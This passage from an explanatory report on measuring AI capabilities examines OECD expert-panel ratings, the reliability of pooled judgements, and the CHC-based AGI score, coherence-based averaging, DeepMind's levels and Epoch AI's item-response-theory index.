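| PIAAC numeracy, 2016 | 11 | Yes, maybe, no | Majority vote | 22.3 |
| PIAAC numeracy, 2021 | 11 | Five steps | Majority vote | 35.1 |
| PIAAC numeracy, 2022 | 4 specialists | Five steps | Majority vote | 24.0 |
| PISA science, 2022 | 12, then 33 | Confidence from 0 to 100 per cent | Average | 14.5 to 17.3 |

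The OECD attributes the difference between subjects to what the experts already knew. The literacy and science questions consist mostly of text, and researchers had been testing AI on similar material for years. Until 2021, they had paid less attention to mathematical reasoning, and the problems they studied differed from those in PIAAC.

The OECD then asked experts to judge AI on practical tasks from exams that certify or license workers, in fields such as nursing and product design. Experts first judged whether AI and robots could carry out whole tasks and their subtasks. In a second study, they rated AI on scales for the separate capabilities that the tasks require. Breaking up a task in this way should make disagreements easier to understand. Two raters may both say that AI and robots cannot do a nursing task, one because a robot would handle the patient clumsily and the other because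 a language model might misread the notes. After these studies, the OECD concluded that it should not rely on expert judgement alone, and that consensus is especially hard to reach in novel fields. It decided to combine expert judgement with direct tests of AI, which led to the indicators of 2025.

### Why averaging helps, and where it stops helping

If individual raters are this unreliable, the obvious response is to use more of them. The Spearman-Brown formula, from educational testing, predicts how much this helps. If one rater's judgements have reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

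R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Here r is the expected correlation between two such raters' ratings of the same questions. If r is only 0.3, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 3 / (1 + 2.7), or about 0.81, because the raters' mistakes tend to offset one another.

Most of the gain comes from the first few raters. With the same starting value of 0.3, reliability is 0.56 with three raters, 0.84 with 12 and 0.93 with 33. This fits the OECD's science study, in which 33 newcomers gave much the same results as 12 familiar experts. The OECD decided that large panels weren't worth the cost, especially as payment had been important in getting people to take part. If 0.3 is roughly right for the single-author scales in the 2025 indicators, such as manipulation, adding two independent raters to that scale would improve its reliability far more than adding 20 to a scale that already has a dozen.

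But the formula assumes that raters make *separate* mistakes. A simple model of a rating shows why this matters:

rating = true value + error shared by all raters + the rater's own error.

Averaging the ratings of k raters divides the variance of their individual errors by k but does not reduce any error they share. If no one on a panel has heard that a laboratory has just built a system that reads charts, they will all underrate AI on questions with charts, and so would a panel of 1,000 equally uninformed people. A shared error can even make a panel look more reliable, because raters who are wrong in the same way agree with each other.

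The experts who rated AI on numeracy in 2016 may have agreed on a wrong answer. Their average majority was 74 per cent, much higher than in 2021, and they concluded that AI could solve about 80 per cent of the test. The OECD later suggested that they may have overestimated AI because there was so little research on such problems at the time. If so, the panel that agreed more was less accurate. The OECD also found most of the new members in 2021 through recommendations from existing ones, which could encourage shared errors. People tend to recommend colleagues whose work they know and respect, and who may well read the same papers.

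### Clearer instructions

Since most of the disagreement was about what the question meant, the OECD rewrote its instructions before the four mathematics specialists began. It gave them a description of the skills PIAAC is meant to test and nine example questions. It also asked each specialist to describe a single system that could attempt the whole test, and then rate that system on every question.

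The standard deviation between experts fell from 35.1 to 24.0 points, but one specialist still rated AI very low, another mostly high, and two in the middle. This time, they all understood how general the system had to be, but disagreed about timing instead. Research on mathematical reasoning was moving so fast that three of them expected the imaginary one-year project to succeed or nearly succeed. The specialist with the lowest ratings judged AI as it was that month, although he agreed that it could probably solve the test within a year. The OECD concluded that its instructions should set a shorter time frame.

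It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new instructions, because the second group was also smaller, knew more about the subject, and answered nine months later. The spread was fairly small in the science study, which used the new instructions, but also in the literacy studies, which used the old ones. The studies do support collecting written explanations. The OECD learned from the experts' comments and discussions that they had been answering different questions, and it could not have learned this from the ratings alone.

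A panel that assigns levels should state whether it is rating existing systems or what a good team could build in a year, because this choice could easily change a rating by a level.

### Delphi rounds

In a Delphi study, experts first give their ratings independently and anonymously. The organiser then shows them how the group answered and lets them revise their ratings, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity is supposed to stop a famous or forceful member from dominating, and the feedback spreads information that only some of the experts had.

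The OECD used a looser version in 2021. It sent each expert their own ratings beside the group's averages, then held a four-hour online discussion of the most disputed questions. When it reopened the survey afterward, none of the 11 experts changed any ratings.

Delphi rounds may still work in other settings. These experts had already spent hours on 113 questions and may not have wanted to go through them again. Feedback of this kind also helps most when people disagree about facts. An expert who is thinking of a general system has no reason to change a rating after learning that others were thinking of a narrow one. The organisers could have settled the definition first and asked everyone to start again, which is roughly what they did with the four specialists.

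Even when ratings converge in a Delphi study, some members may have changed theirs because they learned something and others because they were tired of being outnumbered. A panel that uses the method should therefore publish its first-round ratings as well as its final ones.

### Weighting experts by their record

Averages and majority votes give every expert equal weight. An alternative is to give more weight to those who have been right before. The organiser includes some questions whose answers are known, or soon will be, and uses each expert's performance on these to weight their answers to the rest. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 studies from a range of fields. Performance weighting did better in 26 of them when tested on questions that had not been used to set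 the weights.

In some of its PIAAC calculations, the OECD gave less weight to experts who had chosen 25 or 75 per cent than to those who had chosen 0 or 100, which rewards confidence rather than accuracy. This weighting barely changed the scores for most of the numeracy test, but it lowered AI's score on the hardest questions from 40 to 25 per cent and reduced the number of questions with a majority from 53 to 42. Since the numeracy panel was both confident and divided, there is little reason to think that its most confident members knew the most.

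Weighting experts by accuracy should be easier for AI than for most subjects. A volcanologist may wait decades to learn whether a forecast was right, but an evaluator can run a model on a set of tasks in an afternoon. A panel could predict the results for 50 tasks, check each member's accuracy, and only then rate the abilities that nobody can test directly. The main doubt is whether skill carries over, since an expert who predicts a model's exam results very well may be no better than anyone else at judging its creativity.

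### Ratings compared with real test results

The OECD has one direct check on whether the experts were right. In 2023, it commissioned researchers to run two of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on PISA questions in reading, mathematics and science, and compared their performance with that of 15-year-old students. Experts had rated 16 of the science questions in 2022. GPT-3.5, which had come out shortly before the experts gave their ratings, answered 12 of the 16 correctly.

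The experts' ratings matched GPT-3.5's results fairly well. Of the 12 questions that GPT-3.5 solved, the experts had rated 11 highly and given the other an average of 47 per cent. Of the four that it failed, they had narrowly rated two as likely to be solvable, at 55 and 62 per cent. The OECD concludes that experts can correctly assess the state of the art, even though they are unsure about many details.

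If any average above 50 per cent counts as a yes, the experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions. Saying that AI could solve all of them would have been right for 12. The kappa for agreement between the experts and the model's results is about 0.45, which is clearly better than chance, but with so few questions, one or two different answers would change it a lot.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts either. They were rating what a team could achieve by adapting current techniques, but the researchers tested GPT-3.5 without that kind of adaptation. On the other hand, the OECD had published these questions years earlier, so some of them may have been in GPT-3.5's training data. Its results would then be a poor guide to how well it handles new questions of the same kind.

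No such check exists for the PIAAC ratings of 2021, but other tests from the period offer some clues. The experts often had in mind GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. According to the OECD, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues tested GPT-3 on exam questions in 57 subjects before he became one of the four mathematics specialists. It answered 44 per cent correctly on average and was weakest in subjects that require quantitative reasoning. These results support the numeracy pessimists if the question was about existing models, but they don't refute the optimists, who were thinking about what someone could build from such models in a year.

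The science result also comes from a subject where expert ratings are least needed. The experts could draw on years of published tests of how AI handles written questions, and an evaluator who doubted them could test the model directly. Experts are needed most where good tests are lacking, but the OECD's studies suggest that they disagree more when they have less published evidence. The accuracy of the science ratings is therefore weak support for the 2025 ratings of creativity or social interaction, but better support for the language rating, for which the experts had plenty of benchmarks.

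### Forecasts

The OECD also asked its experts to forecast how AI would perform in 2026. In 2016, three panel members expected AI to solve 91 per cent of the literacy questions at level 3 and 80 per cent of the hardest ones. For numeracy, their figures were 86 and 40 per cent. These three had been the most sceptical about numeracy, and their forecast for the hardest numeracy questions was lower than the full panel's estimate of what AI could already do. By 2021, most of the 11 experts expected AI to solve every literacy and numeracy question by 2026, and the four specialists agreed about numeracy.

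The date set by that forecast has now arrived. In 2021, the experts named AI's difficulty with charts, images and mixed formats as one of the main obstacles. Leading models now accept text and images together and solve mathematics far harder than a travel claim requires, so the forecast is probably right or very nearly right. To check it properly, someone would have to run a current model several times on all 113 questions and publish the result for each. They would also have to settle the old argument about whether a single system must pass the whole test.

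Other experts have erred in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. By definition, at least half of the panel was that cautious or more so. This looks very much like a shared error, which a larger panel of similar experts would not have removed.

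To rate a current AI system, an expert has to know what it can do, but to forecast progress, the expert must also guess how much companies will invest, which methods will work and how soon. Someone could be excellent at rating and poor at forecasting, so the institute's finding does not show that expert ratings of current AI are too low. The PIAAC forecast doesn't show that experts are good at predicting AI either, because the test has a maximum score, and once experts expect AI to reach it, their forecast can't be too low.

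Rating present systems and forecasting progress overlap, however, when a field moves quickly. An expert who last looked closely at AI a year ago has to estimate what has changed since, which is a small forecast. If experts tend to underestimate progress, their ratings of present systems may also be too low, particularly for abilities outside their own research. A panel can reduce this risk by giving its members recent test results and time with the newest systems before they rate them.

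## Definitions of general intelligence scored on tests of human abilities

Dan Hendrycks, one of the four mathematics specialists who rated AI for the OECD in 2022, later helped to design a score based on the tests psychologists use to measure intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten kinds, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a system with a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI. They gave 27 per cent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 57 per cent to GPT-5.

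The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has written extensively about the theory of intelligence the score is based on.

### The theory behind the ten domains

That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. It rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out which tests measure the same thing. Researchers give many people many different tests and calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates. People who do well on a vocabulary test, for example, tend to do well on a general knowledge test too, and the link with a test of reaction time is weaker. Factor analysis explains such patterns by supposing that a few latent abilities lie behind the scores. With a single ability, the model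 is

score on a test = loading × ability + a part specific to that test.

A test's loading on an ability is how strongly the test reflects that ability. If two tests share only one ability and their scores are standardized, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on it. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, would produce a correlation of 0.56. The researcher looks for the abilities and loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations.

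The abilities found in this way also correlate with one another, so CHC theory arranges them in three layers. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes these layers as general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this design.

Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. If everyone could do something equally well, scores on it would not vary, and no factor would appear for it.

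Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten domains on CHC's broad abilities. Their appendix links the domains to 13 broad abilities, because they combined two under general knowledge and three under speed. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of a robot's sensors and motors.

### Tasks, points and two profiles

The table shows the domains, some of their tasks and the points each model received.

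| Domain (10 points each) | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense; science, social science and history exams; popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a manual; writing an essay; proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles; inferring what someone knows; planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
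| Working memory | Reordering a list; comparing two tunes; answering questions about a film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a name, story or procedure after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images; rotating shapes; solving mazes | 0 | 4 |
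| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; speaking naturally; keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly; moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some points depend on published benchmarks. For example, a system earns the two points for arithmetic if it answers more than 95 per cent of a set of school word problems correctly. Other points depend on human exams. A system earns both science points if it gets top marks in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, in two of physics, chemistry and biology.

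For induction, the ability to discover a rule from examples, the paper uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. A system earns no points for a score below the human median, one point for a score at or above it, and two points from the 90th percentile. It takes the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, so it can earn up to four points. For many other tasks, including holding a natural conversation, the paper gives examples but no numerical pass mark.

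GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 12 of those points came from tasks that involve images or sound. GPT-4 could not earn these 12 because it was scored as a system that could neither see nor hear. The other 18 came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge. Neither model earned any points for long-term storage or any of the four points for avoiding hallucination.

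The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58 per cent, one point more than the later version, which doesn't explain the change. The scores that Fourati reproduces from the first version show that GPT-5's marks for vision, hearing, speed and both kinds of long-term memory stayed the same. In the later version it has full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so it must have lost the point in general knowledge, reasoning or working memory. The difference is small, but it shows that the authors could arrive at two different totals for the same model.

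### Where judgement enters

Hendrycks and colleagues chose CHC because they consider it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and they cite papers on its limitations. But researchers who accept the theory can still divide abilities into different domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five domains from CHC, including sensory and motor ability, and gives a model 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues reduce the ten domains to two, reasoning in new situations and acquired knowledge, to model how using AI might affect human thinking. They used fewer domains than Hendrycks and colleagues because they needed a simple model rather than a detailed diagnosis.

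Weighting the ten domains equally is another choice. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving it extra weight. The authors decided against this because the same may not be true of AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The total is fairly robust to this decision. Leaving out any one domain and weighting the other nine equally would have given GPT-5 a score between 52 and 63 per cent.

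The weights *within* domains get less explanation. Planning a sequence of actions is worth one point, the same as moving a virtual mouse quickly. Transcribing speech is worth four, as much as avoiding hallucination. A company choosing an AI system to draft legal advice would probably want very different weights.

Pass marks also hide a lot of variation. To earn the four hallucination points, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Cutting the rate from 50 to 6 per cent would earn nothing, but a further cut to 4 per cent would earn all four points. Visual reasoning is scored in a similar way. A system earns two points if it scores above 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, and otherwise earns none.

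Many of the pass marks are also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile, and full marks for algebra and geometry require solving problems from mathematics competitions. The authors say that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. They give no total for any actual person, but most graduates would presumably score well below 100. But Benjamin Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that 100 per cent represents the human level. His readers could easily conclude that GPT-5 is a little over halfway to matching an ordinary person, which the score doesn't show.

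### Tools and long context

The authors test most abilities much like a closed-book exam. They switch off web search for tests of common sense and hallucination, but allow it for current affairs because no model could otherwise know the latest news. For long-term storage, the evaluator must start a new session before asking what the system remembers, so that it can't reread the earlier conversation.

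These rules reflect the view that working around a missing ability is different from having it. Many developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long context (the text it can take in at once) or connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that a long context takes a lot of computation and becomes unworkable when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience, and that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

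This is a good reason to test the model alone if the aim is to find out what researchers still have to invent, but a weaker one for an employer, who mainly cares whether the assistant remembers last week's instructions. If the harness saves notes to a file and the model reads them the next day, one grader might treat the file as part of the system and award points for storage, while another might call it an external tool and award none. The rules ban external tools in this domain but give only internet search as an example, so up to 10 points could depend on how the grader interprets the ban.

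### Who did the marking

The paper doesn't report who graded GPT-4 and GPT-5, how many graders there were, or how often they agreed. The authors describe their definition as a collection of tasks that anyone can use to assess a system by hand, with the best tests available at the time. They expect different people to give different scores and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement seems reasonable.

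This flexibility lets an evaluator replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one without rewriting the definition, and rephrase questions to check that a model hasn't memorised the answers. But it also makes a published score partly a matter of judgement, with the same weaknesses as the OECD's ratings. Two graders could disagree about whether a synthetic voice sounds robotic, or whether a summary captures the main conflict in a film. Two teams could measure this disagreement by scoring the same model separately and publishing their marks for every task, but no such comparison seems to have appeared.

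The authors keep their two sets of Raven's puzzles private, which prevents developers from training models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the induction marks. They also tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which adjusts thinking time automatically. The model might have scored higher on reasoning in a setting that always made it think at length.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. Checking this would require a new round of scoring, but in August 2026 the website on which they present the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The score has therefore been updated more slowly than its design allows. Most of the tasks take minutes or hours to run, but someone has to organise the testing and grade the answers.

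### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a list of human abilities because humans are the only known example of general intelligence. They want to test abilities separately, because a system may otherwise use a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, credits the approach with fixing its ten domains in advance. A developer can't pass by excelling in a few favourable areas, and nobody can drop a domain after seeing the results without announcing the change. But the paper also points out that, although the theory is independent, test adaptation, weighting and the final verdict are choices made for AI, and that evaluators should disclose them.

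CHC describes how people differ from one another, so it may not fit AI models. Psychologists group vocabulary with general knowledge because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, perhaps because both come from reading and schooling. AI models may differ from each other for other reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies showing that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing power used in training.

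They also concede that reasoning may not predict other abilities in AI as it does in people, and use this to justify equal weights. But the grouping of tests into domains comes from the same kind of correlations, so if these are unreliable for setting weights, they can't simply be assumed to hold for the domains. Checking this would require a new factor analysis of scores from many AI systems, far more than two, on the same tasks.

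A test can also measure something different when a machine takes it. When a person repeats a list of words in a new order, the hard part is remembering the words. A language model has the list in its context, so the task is closer to copying from a page. GPT-4 got full marks for textual working memory, but this is weak evidence that it has anything like a person's working memory.

In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they slow down when the word names a different colour. To earn the point for rapid naming, an AI system must slow down by less than 90 milliseconds. A small delay in a person suggests good control over the habit of reading, but a machine might show no delay simply because it processes colours and words differently.

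*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the human standard. It argues that people vary with education, culture and the tools they have, so "human level" has no fixed meaning. It also argues that people are specialists of a sort, adapted to a particular environment, and fail at large sums that any calculator can do. The first point is a fair criticism of vague claims about human-level AI, but evaluators can largely address it by naming a population and testing a sample of it. The second matters less here, since Hendrycks and colleagues only claim to measure the kind of generality that people have.

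According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence, but AI researchers have mostly argued about it without drawing on the study of human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues do draw on that research, but their AGI score is a sum of points, not an estimate of g, which psychologists infer from the correlations among tests.

Most of these objections do not undermine the score when it is used as a checklist. It is useful to know that a system can't remember yesterday's conversation, however its abilities are organised. The objections are stronger when someone treats passing a few tasks as evidence of a general ability. We know enough about how pupils learn to infer that one who does well on ten algebra problems can probably solve an eleventh that looks different. An evaluator would have to test directly whether the same is true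 of an AI system.

### Replacing the average

Adding up points lets strengths offset weaknesses. A system could get full marks in nine domains, remember nothing from one day to the next, and still score 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to warn that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside it. Fourati, also in October 2025, proposed changing the calculation.

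He uses the generalised mean, a family of averages controlled by a number p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

generalised mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, so mathematicians use its limit, the geometric mean. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

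A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an average of (90 + 10) / 2 = 50. Its geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, and its harmonic mean is 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18. The table compares it with a more balanced system.

| Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 60 and 30 | 45 | 42 | 40 | 30 |

The first system ranks higher than the second on the ordinary average and lower on every other measure. The test scores and weights are the same in each case, so the difference in ranking comes only from the choice of average.

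Fourati calculates the generalised mean for every value of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. He calls this average a coherence-based score. Using the first version of the AGI scores, he gets 24 per cent for GPT-5, compared with its ordinary average of 58 per cent, and 7 per cent for GPT-4.

GPT-5's zero for long-term storage greatly affects these figures. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with 0.000001, and reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5. However, his formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and a score of 0.000001 on that scale would give about 10 per cent. The result is 16 per cent only if the 0.000001 is on a scale from 0 to 1.

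The coherence-based score is less sensitive to this choice, and would be about 22 per cent with a true zero. But any system with a zero in one domain scores almost zero for half the range of p. The imaginary system with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would average 90 per cent but have a coherence-based score below 40 per cent.

Small changes to a score near zero can also have a very large effect on the geometric mean. Fourati imagines a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 out of 100 for storage. Its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would jump from 16 to about 55 per cent. The same jump could happen without any change to the model if a grader decided that saved notes count as memory. A stricter average therefore needs more reliable grading, particularly in the weakest domains, and there is no published evidence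 that the AGI score is reliable.

Fourati argues that the stricter averages are closer to how minds work. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memory, and in many engineered systems the weakest part limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly use the example of an engine held back by its worst components. The argument is persuasive for jobs that need every ability at once. An assistant managing a six-month project can't make up for losing its memory every night by being excellent at calculus. But translation doesn't require keeping a musical beat, so the average of 58 may describe a system's usefulness as a translator better than the stricter 24.

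He also points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are not measured in the same units, and GPT-5 scored far higher on many other benchmarks.

For GPT-5, the choice of average affects the total score much more than the weights do. Leaving out a domain changes the total by about six points at most, while Fourati's different averages give scores from 58 per cent down to zero. Anyone who publishes a single score should therefore say which average they used and why, and include the domain scores so that readers can try a different average.

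### Google DeepMind's levels and its later taxonomy

In 2023, two years before the AGI score, a team at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI". It rates systems on how well they perform (depth) and how many kinds of task they can handle (breadth). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the team hoped the scale would help people compare models and assess risks, as the levels of autonomous driving do for cars.

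The performance levels compare AI with people. An "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A separate axis distinguishes narrow systems from general ones, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman but narrow. This is clearer than a single number, which would have to combine the program's skill at chess with its inability to do anything else.

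Most readers understand percentiles, but to use them an evaluator needs a list of tasks, results from skilled adults on each one, and a rule for how many tasks a general system must pass. Morris and colleagues defined the levels without supplying a test with all three. Todd similarly complains that requiring "a wide range" of tasks is vague, and presents the ten domains of 2025 as an improvement.

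Sources disagree even about where the scale placed the models of 2023. *AGI Defined*, a summary of the proposal, reports that the team considered large multimodal models to be "emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the team placed them at "competent" narrow AI and at no level of AGI. A model that writes a decent essay but makes arithmetic errors could fit either description, and without an agreed test, nobody can settle which fits better.

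DeepMind has since tried to close this gap. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Morris and two others who helped write the levels, published a taxonomy of ten cognitive faculties and a procedure for testing them. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* describes the procedure in three steps. Evaluators first test AI systems on a broad range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers haven't seen. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults. Finally, they work out where each system falls in the range of human results.

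The second step is the main advance on both earlier schemes because it would replace an imagined well-educated adult with the measured results of real people. This would largely answer the complaint that "human level" has no fixed meaning. It also sets a lower bar, since a representative sample includes people of every level of education.

The tests are still incomplete. Google launched a competition on Kaggle, a data science contest website, inviting outsiders to design evaluations for five of the ten faculties.

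According to a summary by Enterprise DNA, the ten faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition, and a system would have to match the median person in all ten to count as AGI. If that is right, DeepMind has chosen the strictest way of combining results, because whether a system qualifies depends on its weakest faculty. A system that beat 99 per cent of people in nine faculties but only 45 per cent in the tenth would not count as AGI.

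Using DeepMind's taxonomy would also change the profile of current models. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, none of which is a separate faculty in that taxonomy. In the other seven domains it earned 28 points out of 70, or 40 per cent. Both lists come from research on human cognition, but an evaluator who used DeepMind's would probably report fewer strengths.

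## Estimating one ability score from many benchmarks

Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score and Google DeepMind's taxonomy both start from human-written lists of abilities. Epoch AI instead produces its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting a formula from educational testing to a table of test results.

### Item response theory in schools

Exam boards often need to compare pupils who sat different papers. A mark of 60 on a hard paper may be worth more than 75 on an easy one, but the marks alone don't show how much more. Item response theory (IRT) solves this by putting pupils and questions on one scale. In a common version, the chance that a pupil answers a question correctly is

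chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the pupil's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly.

If a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a pupil with ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance of getting it right, and a pupil with ability −1 has a 27 per cent chance. If the discrimination were 3, their chances would be 95 and 5 per cent, so the question would separate them much better. But it would hardly separate pupils with abilities of 2 and 3, who would both nearly always get it right.

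A question therefore gives the most information about pupils who have a roughly even chance of answering it correctly. Computerised exams can use this by giving a pupil harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. Jo and Wilson note that IRT underlies many of today's adaptive standardised tests. Marks can be compared even when pupils see different questions, because the formula accounts for each question's difficulty.

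### From questions to whole benchmarks

Ho and colleagues use the same curve, with AI models in place of pupils and whole benchmarks in place of questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination. The result is the share of the benchmark that the model should get right, which is 50 per cent when C equals D.

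Discrimination depends on how varied the questions are in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, and scores rise sharply once models reach that level. If they range from trivial to very hard, scores rise slowly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a discrimination of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20 to 80 per cent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a discrimination of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ability.

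Guessing complicates the formula. On multiple-choice questions with four options, even a hopeless model gets about 25 per cent right. With a discrimination of 0.1, the formula would place every such model 11 points below the benchmark's difficulty, however bad it was. The usual correction is

corrected score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score),

which turns 25 per cent into zero and 62.5 per cent into 50. Ho and colleagues mention the problem, although their equation runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Epoch now normalises scores, presumably with a correction of this kind.

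### What two scores imply about one model

Suppose that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a discrimination of 0.1. These numbers are invented for illustration. A model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. Rearranging the formula gives its capability:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a.

A score of 88% on the easy benchmark implies an ability of 130 + ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 0.1, or 149.9. A score of 27% on the hard one implies 160 + ln(0.27 / 0.73) / 0.1, or 150.1. The two percentages are far apart but indicate nearly the same ability. Putting scores on one ability scale in this way lets Epoch compare models that took different tests.

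The same formula shows why a saturated benchmark is a poor guide to ability. The table shows how much one extra percentage point on the easy benchmark raises the estimate.

| Rise in score | Capability before | Capability after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 51 per cent | 130.0 | 130.4 | 0.4 |
| 88 to 89 per cent | 149.9 | 150.9 | 1.0 |
| 95 to 96 per cent | 159.4 | 161.8 | 2.3 |
| 98 to 99 per cent | 168.9 | 176.0 | 7.0 |

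If the benchmark has 200 questions, luck alone will typically move a score of 98 per cent by about one percentage point either way. The implied capability then ranges from about 165 to 176. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so this one benchmark couldn't distinguish a new model from one released nine months earlier. A few errors in the answer key would distort the estimate even more. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where a rise from 1 to 2 per cent also raises the implied capability by seven points.

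Real scores rarely agree on a capability as closely as 88 and 27 do. If the model had scored 40 per cent on the hard benchmark, that score would imply a capability of 156, while the easy benchmark would still imply 150. The paper's method chooses the capability that minimises the squared errors in the predicted scores, which here would be about 155. This is closer to the hard benchmark's estimate because a few points of capability hardly change the predicted score on the easy one. This is what Epoch AI's *FAQ* means by giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, though nobody sets those weights by hand.

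### Fitting the whole table

Epoch doesn't know the difficulty or discrimination of real benchmarks, so it has to estimate them along with the models' capabilities. The paper's dataset covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but its 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, so the formula predicts 50 per cent for everything. They then use a computer to adjust all the numbers until it can't reduce the total squared error any further. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates finite, because otherwise the estimated capability of a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would grow without limit.

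This method works only if enough models have taken several of the same benchmarks. If older models took only an easy benchmark and newer models took only a hard one, the results would show which new models were better, but not how they compared with the old ones. This is because adding 20 points to the hard benchmark's difficulty and to every new model's capability would leave every predicted score unchanged.

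A single model that took both benchmarks would be enough to estimate the gap between their difficulties. If it scored 88 per cent on the easier benchmark and 27 per cent on the harder one, the gap would be 30 points. But the comparison between old and new models would depend on that one model. If a better harness had raised its score on the harder benchmark from 27 to 35 per cent, the gap would shrink to 26 points, and every newer model's ability score would drop by four. Ho and colleagues therefore exclude models with three scores or fewer. Epoch's current, stricter rule requires at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, the range in which scores are informative.

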